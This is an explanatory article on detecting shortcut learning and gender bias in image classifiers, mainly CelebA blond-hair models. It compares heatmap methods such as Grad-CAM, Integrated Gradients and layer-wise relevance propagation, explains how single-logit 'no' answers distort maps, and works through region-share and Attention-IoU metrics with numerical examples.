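To find out how to add an attribute, the researchers collected the codes of photographs with and without it and fitted a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets is the attribute vector. Adding this vector to a code produces a similar face with more of the attribute, and subtracting it produces one with less. They then calculated what they call score sensitivity:

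*S*(*d*) = average over *z* of [*f*(*G*(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*z*))]

Here *z* is a latent code, *d* the attribute vector, *G* the generator and *f* the classifier's output for smiling, between 0 and 1. If an attribute should be irrelevant to smiling, such as facial hair, a large positive or negative value suggests a bias. Denton and colleagues found several such values. A value near zero doesn't rule out a bias, because increases for some faces can cancel out decreases for others.

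The researchers chose not to edit the Male attribute. They objected to its two categories and pointed out that an edit based on it would change many features at once that people associate with men or women. They recommended editing observable features instead. For a blond-hair classifier, that could mean adding a beard to one copy of a photograph and removing make-up from another. Each edit would test only one sign of gender that the classifier might use.

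The main risk is that an edit changes more than one attribute. Few men in CelebA are blond, so the bearded people mostly have darker hair, and an attribute vector for beards may darken the hair as well. The output for "blond" would then fall because the hair is darker, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier was using the beard. Denton and colleagues faced the same problem because smiling correlates with several other CelebA labels. Before calculating each vector, they balanced smiling and gender between the photographs with the attribute and those without it. For a blond-hair classifier, the equivalent would be to balance hair colour.

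Newer methods often use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Many also search for a small change that reverses the classifier's answer, rather than choosing an edit and measuring the response. The auditor then looks at what changed. Delzer and Bender used one such method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. Its diffusion model keeps the edited image realistic. Without it, the search could find a faint noise pattern that reverses the answer but doesn't reveal which cue matters. The method is also designed to change only one feature at a time. If it edits the same photograph several times, it blocks changes it has already used so that later edits reveal other cues.

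A judge then decides whether the edited image really belongs to the new class. The judge can be a person, but Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data. They call an edit true if the judge agrees that the class has changed and false if not. If the smiling classifier changes its answer to "smiling" when the watermark becomes bolder and the mouth stays the same, the edit is false and points to a shortcut. A false edit for blond hair would change the answer to "blond" by altering the face while the hair stayed dark.

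Gender is a difficult cue for this method because an edit restricted to one feature can change a beard or make-up, but not everything that distinguishes men from women. Delzer and Bender also trained their diffusion model on the same small, biased set as the classifier, so it had few examples that broke the usual pairing of hair colour and gender. Even so, adding the false edits to the training data raised worst-group accuracy on blond hair from 38.2% to 52.1%. The edits probably did change features that the classifier was misusing, though some of the gain may have come from having more images of the rare groups.

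### What a probe can tell

Achara and colleagues fitted probes that predicted gender almost equally well across all their models, from the most biased to the balanced, so the probes could not show whether a network used gender. For the ResNet-50, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.972 and 0.985 across the series, while worst-group accuracy rose substantially.

A very low AUC would be more useful, because a network can't use information it doesn't encode. But a linear probe on one layer could miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

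Achara and colleagues also tried to remove gender from the networks. They used a linear probe to find a direction in each network's features along which men and women differ, then subtracted that component before the last layer calculated its answer. The predictions of the biased and balanced models barely changed. The biased model's poor worst-group accuracy suggests that it nevertheless used gender, and Achara and colleagues conclude that reliance on gender does not depend on a single direction. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, similarly notes that bias can persist in a network's features after this kind of removal.

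### Varying how strongly the network encodes the attribute

Brown and colleagues developed a more thorough test called shortcut testing. They train many versions of a network that encode the protected attribute to different degrees, then check whether the versions that encode it more strongly also treat groups more unequally. If the network doesn't use the attribute, encoding it more or less strongly should have no consistent effect on the inequality.

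Their main example was a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, with age as the protected attribute. They added a second output that predicted age from the same features. During training, they multiplied the adjustments from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the features more informative about age, and a negative one made them less so. They trained five models for each of 25 factors, 125 in total.

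For each model, they measured how accurately a linear probe could predict age and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with age. They then calculated the rank correlation between the probe's error and this variation. A larger error means the model encodes age more weakly. A negative correlation therefore means that models that encode age less also have rates that vary less with age, which indicates a shortcut.

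They ran the test on the original data and on two subsampled versions, one biased and one balanced. Patients with and without effusion differed in average age by 11.2 years in the biased version, but had about the same average age in the balanced one.

| Training data | Rank correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
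| Effusion, balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne, original | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The effusion results also show why how well a model encodes an attribute is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. Brown and colleagues chose models from the biased and balanced sets that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age in the biased models and 1.6% in the balanced ones.

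The acne result comes from a network that identifies skin conditions. The network was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause. Changing how strongly the network encoded age had no statistically significant effect on the inequality. Without this test, an auditor would probably have diagnosed a shortcut from the inequality, the network's strong encoding of age, and the fact that patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others.

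That conclusion is less secure than it may appear, because the correlation for acne, −0.177, is close to the −0.224 that Brown and colleagues took as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. Only the effusion result is significant at the usual 5% level, but the test may have missed a weak shortcut for acne. Brown and colleagues say that their method tests whether a shortcut is statistically present, not how strong it is. The method also needs a wide range of encoding strengths and enough test images in every group.

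The test that Achara and colleagues ran on CelebA, which removed one direction from a trained network, is related to this method but much simpler. A full version would train many blond-hair classifiers with a second output for gender. Brown and colleagues advise against using worst-group accuracy to measure inequality, because it also falls when a model gets worse at the whole task. The accuracy gap between blond men and blond women would be a better measure, but it would be noisy because the official test set has only 180 blond men. Because the full version compares many retrained networks, its result would apply to the training set-up and not directly to the particular model whose heatmaps are being checked.

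## How is a heatmap made for a yes-or-no attribute?

Most blond-hair classifiers output a single number, the logit *z*, which is positive for "blond" and negative for "not blond". The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50%. A heatmap relates the logit to places in the picture. Different heatmap methods can give different maps for the same network and photograph because they measure different things. The most popular method was designed for networks with a separate output for each class. On a single-output network, it gives misleading maps when the answer is "no" unless it is corrected.

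### Six methods

Some methods compare the photograph with a baseline, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. The last column of the table is for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for a ResNet-50.

| Method | What a score measures | Baseline | Values in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the pixel | None | 224 × 224 |
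| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over noisy copies of the photograph | None | 224 × 224 |
| Integrated Gradients | The pixel's contribution to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the photograph | An image, usually black | 224 × 224 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The pixel's share of the output, for or against "yes" | No image, but an output of 0 is the reference point | 224 × 224 |
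| Grad-CAM | How far the features present at a place raise the output | None | 7 × 7 |
| Occlusion | How much the output falls when a patch hides the place | The colour of the patch | 27 × 27, for 16-pixel patches moved 8 pixels at a time |

The input gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The size of a pixel's weight then shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it for images very close to a given photograph *x*. The weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value. A colour pixel has three values, and the method keeps the largest rate, ignoring its sign:

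*M*(*i*, *j*) = max over colours *c* of |∂*z*/∂*x*(*i*, *j*, *c*)|

Because the formula ignores signs, the map is the same for "blond" and "not blond".

These maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to people, and they show this happening for one pixel. Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph *n* times and average the resulting maps:

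*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

*SmoothGrad* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. These findings are based on judging the maps by eye, and a clearer map isn't necessarily more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, which leaves noise in the average.

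Gradients also fail when the output has stopped responding to a cue that it depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). As *x* rises from 0 to 2, *f* rises from 0 to 1. But *f* is already flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and *x* appears not to matter. Similarly, a classifier may be so certain that hair is blond that a slightly lighter shade makes no difference. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline *x*′ to the photograph:

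IG(*i*) = (*x*(*i*) − *x*′(*i*)) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*(*i*) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in *f*. In general, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). In practice, users approximate the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps, and can check that the scores add up to this difference.

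A black baseline is a poor choice for hair colour. A black pixel equals the baseline, so its score is 0 however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. Black hair could likewise be the reason for a "not blond" output and receive almost no score. A black baseline may also fail the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to choose a baseline whose output is close to 0. Their outputs were probabilities, so an output near 0 meant that the object was absent. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a blond-hair classifier may well give a black image a strongly negative logit.

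Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used in the horse example, works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, first give the output neuron a relevance equal to the output itself. Each neuron *k* then passes its relevance *R*(*k*) back to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Neuron *i*, with activity *a*(*i*) and a connection of weight *w*(*i*, *k*), receives:

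*R*(*k*) × *a*(*i*)*w*(*i*, *k*) / Σ *a*(*h*)*w*(*h*, *k*), summed over all neurons *h* that feed into *k*

If two neurons contributed 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. The total stays the same at every layer. The pixels end up with positive scores for evidence of blond hair and negative scores for evidence against it.

The division becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel out. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* therefore adds a constant to the denominator when it applies the method to yes-or-no questions about tissue images. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the scores depend on how the network is wired, so two networks that give the same output for every input can get different maps.

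Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps. Each is a 7 by 7 grid that records where in the picture one learned feature is present. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the output *y* with respect to every value in feature map *A*ₖ, then averages over the 49 positions to get a weight for that feature:

αₖ = (1/49) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

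The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to 0:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Stretching these 49 values to the size of the photograph produces the smooth overlay. Each value corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the fringe and the forehead may share a square. The value also depends on pixels well outside its square, because the earlier layers combine information from neighbouring places.

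Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013) slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. The patch size and step in the table come from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) and require 729 runs of the network on a 224-pixel photograph.

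Occlusion has the advantage of changing the picture itself, but the patch also adds new content to it. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) masked irrelevant parts of brain scans with black patches, which pushed a network towards the answer "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Similarly, a black patch over blond hair might lower the output for "blond" partly because the patch looks like dark hair.

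### Why "no" needs its own map

Grad-CAM can make a heatmap for either output of a network with separate outputs for "cat" and "dog". But a blond-hair classifier with a single logit has a score only for "blond". Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, and Serianni and colleagues point out that standard Grad-CAM then highlights only the evidence for "yes", even if the network predicts "no".

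A small invented network shows how misleading this can be. It has two feature maps, or channels, one for light hair and one for beards, and it calculates:

*z* = 2 × (total light hair) − 3 × (total beard)

In a photograph of a man with fairly light hair, the light-hair channel is 1 at the hair, and the beard channel is 2 at the chin. The logit is 2 − 6 = −4, so the answer is "not blond", only because of the beard. The gradients are 2 and −3 everywhere, so these are also the Grad-CAM weights.

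| | Hair | Chin |
|---|---|---|
| Light-hair channel | 1 | 0 |
| Beard channel | 0 | 2 |
| Standard Grad-CAM (weights 2 and −3) | 2 | −6, set to 0 |
| Corrected Grad-CAM (weights −2 and 3) | −2, set to 0 | 6 |

The standard map puts all its weight on the hair, and an auditor would conclude that the network was doing its job.

The correction is to take the gradient of |*z*| instead of *z*. This changes nothing when *z* is positive. When *z* is negative, |*z*| equals −*z*, so every weight changes sign and the map shows the evidence for "no". In the example, all the weight moves to the chin.

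Serianni and colleagues show that this is equivalent to explaining the predicted class of a network with two outputs. Replacing *z* with −*z* in the formula for *p* gives the probability of "no", so *z* and −*z* act as the scores of the two classes. *Grad-CAM* had already reversed the gradients in this way, but to find regions that count against a class such as "cat".

Some yes-or-no classifiers have two outputs, one for each answer. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) recommends making the heatmap from the difference between them, because only the difference affects the decision. A feature that raises both outputs equally could dominate a heatmap made from only one output without affecting the answer.

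Methods that keep the signs of their scores, such as Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, don't need the correction because negative scores already mark evidence for "no". Occlusion also shows this evidence, since hiding the beard raises *z*. The evidence disappears only if the display leaves out negative values.

### Blank maps and bright corners

Most CelebA attributes are uncommon, so most correct answers are "no". Zhang, Bieri and Günther used the corrected Grad-CAM to see what a network relies on when it gives the more common answer. Their ResNet-50 predicts all 40 CelebA attributes at once, with one logit for each. They compared an unweighted version with a class-weighted one, in which errors on the rarer answer count more, so that "yes" and "no" have equal total weight for every attribute. About 15% of the training images show blond people, so for the blond attribute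 each of these counts 5.7 times as much as an image of a non-blond person.

This weighting balances hair colour but not gender, so the weighted network is not a reference model like Achara and colleagues'.

The researchers selected frontal faces so that the faces would line up when they averaged the heatmaps. They used the position of the nose relative to the eyes and mouth, which left 10,458 of the 19,962 official test photographs. For each attribute, they marked the blocks of the image where they expected the evidence to be and calculated the region share, the fraction of the heatmap's total score inside those blocks. They counted a blank heatmap as a region share of 0. The table gives average region shares for some attributes, separated by the network's answer.

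| Attribute | Images labelled "yes" | Unweighted, "yes" | Unweighted, "no" | Weighted, "yes" | Weighted, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48.0% | 0.556 | 0.547 | 0.554 | 0.651 |
| Male | 41.9% | 0.986 | 0.889 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Straight hair | 20.9% | 0.381 | 0.311 | 0.397 | 0.439 |
| Blond hair | 14.9% | 0.332 | 0.018 | 0.298 | 0.223 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.710 | 0.001 | 0.770 | 0.571 |
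| Young | 77.9% | 0.330 | 0.962 | 0.734 | 0.900 |
| No beard | 83.4% | 0.181 | 0.527 | 0.732 | 0.527 |

When an attribute was clearly unbalanced, the unweighted network's maps for the more common answer usually had a much lower region share. For "not blond" it was only 0.018. The common answer for "Young" and "No Beard" is "yes", and it has the lower share, so the cause isn't simply that absence is harder to locate than presence. Straight hair is a partial exception. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the marked regions differ in size.

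The average maps for common answers often showed activation in the corners of the image, especially the bottom left, or no activation at all. The network was still usually right when it gave these answers. It called only 1.7% of non-blond people blond and missed 15.3% of blond people. The weighted network made these errors 6.7% and 4.8% of the time, and its average maps showed no activation in the corners.

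Zhang, Bieri and Günther attribute the blank maps to the bias term, a constant that the last layer adds to the logit whatever the picture shows. (This "bias" is unrelated to biased data.) If the constant is strongly negative, the answer is "no" unless the picture contains enough evidence for "yes". They think the corners serve as a second constant. Corners contain nothing useful about the face, so the network could learn to produce the same activity there for every photograph. This is plausible, but they report no direct test of it, such as covering the corners.

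The paper's title says that such classifiers ignore the majority classes, which is more than the maps can show. Suppose a network outputs "no eyeglasses" unless it detects glasses around the eyes. Its output depends on the eye region in every photograph, but Grad-CAM scores only features that are present. When the output depends on a feature being absent, the map may have nothing to highlight.

A shortcut can be hidden in the same way. Suppose another small network has one channel for light hair and one for make-up, with a constant of −6:

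*z* = 2 × (total light hair) + 3 × (total make-up) − 6

A woman with a light-hair value of 2 and a make-up value of 1 gets a logit of 1, so the answer is "blond". A man with the same hair and no make-up gets −2, so the answer is "not blond". The network is wrong about him because it relies on make-up. But his corrected map is blank, because his hair scores −4, which becomes 0, and he has no make-up to score. A blank map therefore doesn't show that the network has no shortcut. Covering the man's mouth with a patch wouldn't reveal this shortcut either, but editing make-up onto his face would, because the answer would change.

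Zhang, Bieri and Günther noticed that the maps for "no earrings" and "no necklace" extended over the face, and suggested that the network was using signs of gender. They did not compare men with women, so their study doesn't test for a gender shortcut. Both of their networks had the same architecture and an unusual loss function, but early experiments with the standard loss and with two outputs gave broadly similar results. Even the weighted network produced some blank maps, especially for very unbalanced attributes.

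### Choices that change the picture

The same method can produce different heatmaps for the same network, for example when the maps explain different outputs. If the network calls a blond man "not blond", a map for the predicted class shows what counted against blond hair, while a map for the true class shows what counted for it. When the audited model answers "not blond" and the reference model answers "blond", their maps for the predicted class may therefore differ only because they show opposite kinds of evidence. Explaining the same class in both models avoids this, but then one of the maps doesn't explain its model's answer.

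For a single photograph, explaining the probability instead of the logit only rescales an input-gradient or Grad-CAM map, but it can greatly change an occlusion map. If hiding a patch lowers the logit from 8 to 5, the probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, so the patch seems unimportant.

The choice of layer also affects the heatmap. An earlier stage of a ResNet-50 would give a finer Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 values, but *Grad-CAM* reports that maps from shallower layers distinguish much less well between classes. Rao and colleagues note that Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods that go back to the pixels explain all of it. When they applied the methods at the same layer, some of them performed essentially the same. A difference between the Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps of a face may therefore come from the layer rather than the method.

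Whether a map is blank can depend on how the method handles negative values. Suppose one feature adds 3 at some place and another subtracts 4. Grad-CAM adds them first, gets −1, and shows 0 because it replaces negative totals with 0. Element-wise Grad-CAM, a variant, removes the negative value first and shows 3. In Zhang, Bieri and Günther's unweighted network, the average region share for "not bald" was 0.001 with Grad-CAM and 0.158 with the element-wise variant. The higher share doesn't mean the variant is more accurate, because its maps for common answers also tended to highlight the mouth, whatever the attribute. According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), some software discards negative gradients but still labels the result Grad-CAM, so readers can't tell from the name alone what a paper computed.

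Researchers usually normalise each map before displaying or comparing it. Serianni and colleagues divide each value by the sum of all values in the map. Scores of 0.02 at the hair and 0.01 at the mouth then look the same as scores of 20 and 10, so the reader can't tell weak evidence from strong. A blank map has a sum of 0 and can't be normalised. Counting its region share as 0 lowers the average, while leaving the map out hides how often the method found nothing. For pixel-level maps, Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map look black.

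Averaging works better for faces than for most pictures because the eyes, mouth and hair fall in roughly the same places once the faces are aligned. It reduces the effect of quirks in single photographs, but it can also hide a cue that matters in only a few of them. If a network relies on beards and one photograph in twenty shows a beard, the chin will be faint in the average map. Rao and colleagues instead sort the maps by how much of their score falls in the expected region, then separately average the best 2%, the worst 2% and several bands in between. They found that most methods performed consistently across the middle of the range but differently at the extremes. For a blond-hair classifier, researchers can also average the maps of each group separately.

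## How is a heatmap turned into a measure of shortcut use?

A heatmap shows which parts of a photograph influenced the classifier, but not how much weight on the face indicates a shortcut. Researchers therefore reduce each map to a number, such as the fraction of its total score that falls on the hair, and average that number over many photographs. The result depends on how they choose the regions and how they handle region size, weak scores and negative values.

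### Why a few images are weak evidence

Papers on heatmaps commonly print a handful of examples. *A matter of attitude* (2023), which proposes a sharper kind of heatmap, points out that none of the four earlier papers it follows said how the examples were chosen. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that researchers may unintentionally pick images that exaggerate a pattern. They may also read their existing beliefs into an ambiguous picture, as in a Rorschach test.

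Choosing images at random prevents cherry-picking, but a small random sample usually misses a rare group. CelebA's official test set has so few blond men that ten images drawn at random contain no blond men about 91% of the time.

People can also misread heatmaps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at sets of four images with their heatmaps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the network. The researchers already knew the approximate answer. The workers were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only three object classes and two kinds of heatmap, but it is a good reason not to rely on an observer's confidence.

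### Where the regions come from

The most careful outlines for CelebA are the hand-drawn masks of CelebAMask-HQ, which *MaskGAN* (2019) introduced. Annotators outlined 19 kinds of region, including hair, eyes, lips and hats, at 512 by 512 pixels, and refined the outlines over several rounds. When something hid part of a feature, they inferred the missing outline. A hair mask may therefore include places where the picture shows a hand or a hat.

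Serianni and colleagues shrink each mask to the size of the much coarser Grad-CAM heatmap. They merge some neighbouring parts, such as the lips and mouth, and leave out skin, clothing and background because these cover large areas.

Most CelebA photographs have no hand-drawn masks, but software can make them automatically. Marani and colleagues made hair and face masks with LangSAM, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) lists the main risks: the software may mislabel a part, miss it, or outline a whole object when the researcher wanted its parts.

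A fixed rectangle is simpler still. Sztukiewicz and colleagues used one for neckties and another for hats. They could then score the same place in photographs with and without a tie, but the tie rectangle also includes the collar, the neck and some background. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) notes the same problem with boxes around slanting objects, such as aeroplanes taking off.

Achara and colleagues can do without named parts: they divide the image into blocks and compare how different models rank them.

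### Region share, thresholded overlap and Attention-IoU

Region share is the easiest score to interpret. If *h*(*i*) is the heatmap's value at place *i*, and *R* is the region:

region share = Σ *h*(*i*) over places in *R* / Σ *h*(*i*) over the whole image

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls this relevance mass accuracy, and Sztukiewicz and colleagues call it the rectangle relevance fraction. The score should be high for a hair mask if a blond-hair classifier relies on hair, and low for a tie rectangle if a smiling classifier ignores ties.

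Thresholded overlap first turns the heatmap into a yes-or-no map. Marani and colleagues rescale each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 and keep the places that score at least 0.7. They then compare the kept places with a mask by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers:

overlap = |kept places ∩ mask| / |kept places ∪ mask|

The heatmap's overlap is calculated separately for the hair and the face. A higher overlap with the face than with the hair suggests a shortcut.

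Serianni and colleagues wanted a score that could compare a heatmap either with a mask or with another heatmap. Ordinary IoU can't do this without a threshold. Neither can the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a heatmap falls inside a mask. Their alternative, Attention-IoU, divides each map by its own sum, so that its values add up to 1, and then calculates:

Attention-IoU = Σ *h*(*i*)*m*(*i*) / Σ [(*h*(*i*) + *m*(*i*))/2]²

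Here *m* is the mask or the second heatmap. The numerator is large when both maps have high values in the same places, and the denominator corresponds to the union. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap.

Suppose a heatmap has only four cells, for the left hair, right hair, eyes and mouth, with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The hair's region share is (0.1 + 0.1)/1 = 0.2. The hair mask is 1, 1, 0, 0, which becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 after division by its sum. The remaining steps are:

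| | Left hair | Right hair | Eyes | Mouth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap *h* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Mask *m* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *h* × *m* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (*h* + *m*)/2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| The same, squared | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.265 |

Attention-IoU is therefore 0.1/0.265, or about 0.38.

For a heatmap of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the hair's region share is 0.8. The products are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.4. The averages are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Their squares are 0.2025, 0.2025, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.41. Attention-IoU is 0.4/0.41, or about 0.98.

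All three scores rank these two heatmaps in the same order, but they rank some others differently. For the overlap column below, each heatmap is divided by its highest value before the 0.7 threshold is applied.

| Heatmap | Region share of hair | Overlap with hair | Attention-IoU with hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
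| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The third heatmap is flat and carries no information, while the fourth has all its weight on one side of the hair. Only region share distinguishes them. Arras and colleagues make the same objection to ordinary IoU, which favours heatmaps that cover the whole object even though a network may need only part of it. For example, one lock may be enough to recognise blond hair. Attention-IoU has this weakness too, so a low value can mean that the heatmap is concentrated on part of the hair rather than that it extends to the face.

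Serianni and colleagues compute two scores, each an average of Attention-IoU over photographs. The mask score compares the target's heatmap with the outline of a facial part. The heatmap score compares the target's heatmap with the heatmap for Male in the same photograph, so a high value suggests a possible shortcut. If the first heatmap in the table were for Male and the second for blond hair, the heatmap score would be 0.16/0.255, or about 0.63, so maps that focus on quite different places can still have a fairly high score.

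Thresholded overlap also depends on the threshold. If the threshold for the first two heatmaps were 0.1 instead of 0.7, every cell would pass, and both would have an overlap of 0.5 with the hair. Marani and colleagues chose 0.7 by looking at the maps, so the score keeps some of the subjectivity it should remove. They later suggest 0.5 as a starting point. They tested how other thresholds affected how well their methods found and reduced bias, but not whether the overlap with the face stayed higher than the overlap with the hair. Grad-CAM needed a higher threshold than another heatmap method to work well, so one threshold may not suit every method.

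### Comparing two models on the same image

Sztukiewicz and colleagues tested whether attempts to remove a bias had reduced a network's use of neckties. They made heatmaps of the same photographs with the original network and with the altered one, and compared the values inside the tie rectangle. Let *v*(*i*) be the original network's value at pixel *i*, *d*(*i*) the altered network's value, and |*R*| the number of pixels in the rectangle.

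The average difference in the region is the mean fall in score:

average difference = (1/|*R*|) Σ [*v*(*i*) − *d*(*i*)] over pixels in *R*

The fraction of pixels with lower scores shows how widespread the fall is:

fraction lower = (number of pixels in *R* where *d*(*i*) < *v*(*i*)) / |*R*|

Suppose the first four-cell heatmap came from the original network and the second from the altered one, and the region is the eyes and mouth. The scores fall by 0.4 at the eyes and 0.2 at the mouth, so the average difference is 0.3 and the fraction of cells with lower scores is 1. A fall of 0.001 in both cells would also give a fraction of 1, so the fraction should be reported with the average difference.

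A third measure tests whether the fall is consistent across photographs. For each photograph, the researchers subtract the altered network's mean score in the rectangle from the original network's. A one-sided *t*-test then checks whether the mean of these differences is above zero, and the measure is 1 if *p* < 0.01 and 0 otherwise. With enough photographs, even a trivial fall will give a 1. The test also treats both networks as fixed, so a significant result doesn't show that retraining them would give the same answer.

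These measures also depend on the overall strength of the maps. If the altered network produced the first heatmap at half strength, the average difference at the eyes and mouth would be 0.2 and the fraction lower would be 1, even though the region share would be the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation is especially prone to this problem because its scores add up to the network's output, so a less confident network produces weaker maps. Dividing each map by its sum first would help if all its values are positive.

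### Segment Attribution Tables

A rectangle or an average map works poorly for a cue that moves from picture to picture, such as a watermark that can appear in any corner. Hinns and Martens designed Segment Attribution Tables to combine heatmaps by the name of the part instead of its position. Software outlines the named parts in each image, and each part becomes a row in a table. Its score is the mean heatmap value over its pixels:

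*ā* = (1/*Z*) Σ *A*(*x*, *y*) over pixels in the part

*A* is the heatmap and *Z* is the number of pixels in the part. Hinns and Martens then take the absolute value of *ā* and rank the parts within the image. The table also lists each part's size, position and total score.

They combine the tables for a whole dataset in two ways. Relative aggregation averages a part's score over only the images in which the software found it, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the score as 0 where the part wasn't found. If a watermark appears in 20 of 100 images with a mean score of 0.5, its relative score is 0.5 and its absolute score is 0.1. The relative score keeps a rare cue visible, but the reader also needs to know how many images contain it. The absolute score depends heavily on how often the software detects each part. Serianni and colleagues' mask score for eyeglasses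 has a similar problem. They averaged it over all test photographs, most of which contain no glasses, so it was low even though the heatmaps may have focused on glasses when they were present.

To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. When at least 15% of the training zebras had a watermark, the tables showed that watermarks strongly influenced the networks. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, so the tables revealed the shortcut at a lower share than accuracy did. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts for the software to outline, so the experiment shows that the tables can measure a suspected shortcut, not that they can find one nobody had thought of.

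### Region size, negative values and the choice of mask

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) cautions about its own results that a large region will collect more of a heatmap's score than a small one even if the heatmap is random. Serianni and colleagues describe Attention-IoU as size invariant, but they prove only that the score stays the same when the heatmap and mask grow or shrink together. A flat heatmap scores 0.8 against a mask that covers half the image and about 0.31 against one that covers a tenth, so scores for the hair and the eyes are not directly comparable.

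*Analyzing Classifiers* corrects for the region's size by dividing the mean score per pixel outside the region by the mean inside it. A flat map then scores 1 whatever the size of the region. The first four-cell heatmap scores 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the hair, and the second scores 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Comparing two models on the same masks also avoids much of the effect of region size.

Very small regions are difficult for any score. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used rank accuracy, which Arras and colleagues introduced. For a mask of *K* pixels, it is the fraction of the *K* pixels with the highest heatmap values that fall inside the mask. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the masks covered an average of 1.4% of the image, rank accuracy ranged from 0.009 to 0.033, while a random heatmap would score about 0.014.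 The average mask had 709 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 that a single Grad-CAM value covers in a standard ResNet, so even a faithful Grad-CAM map could hardly have scored well.

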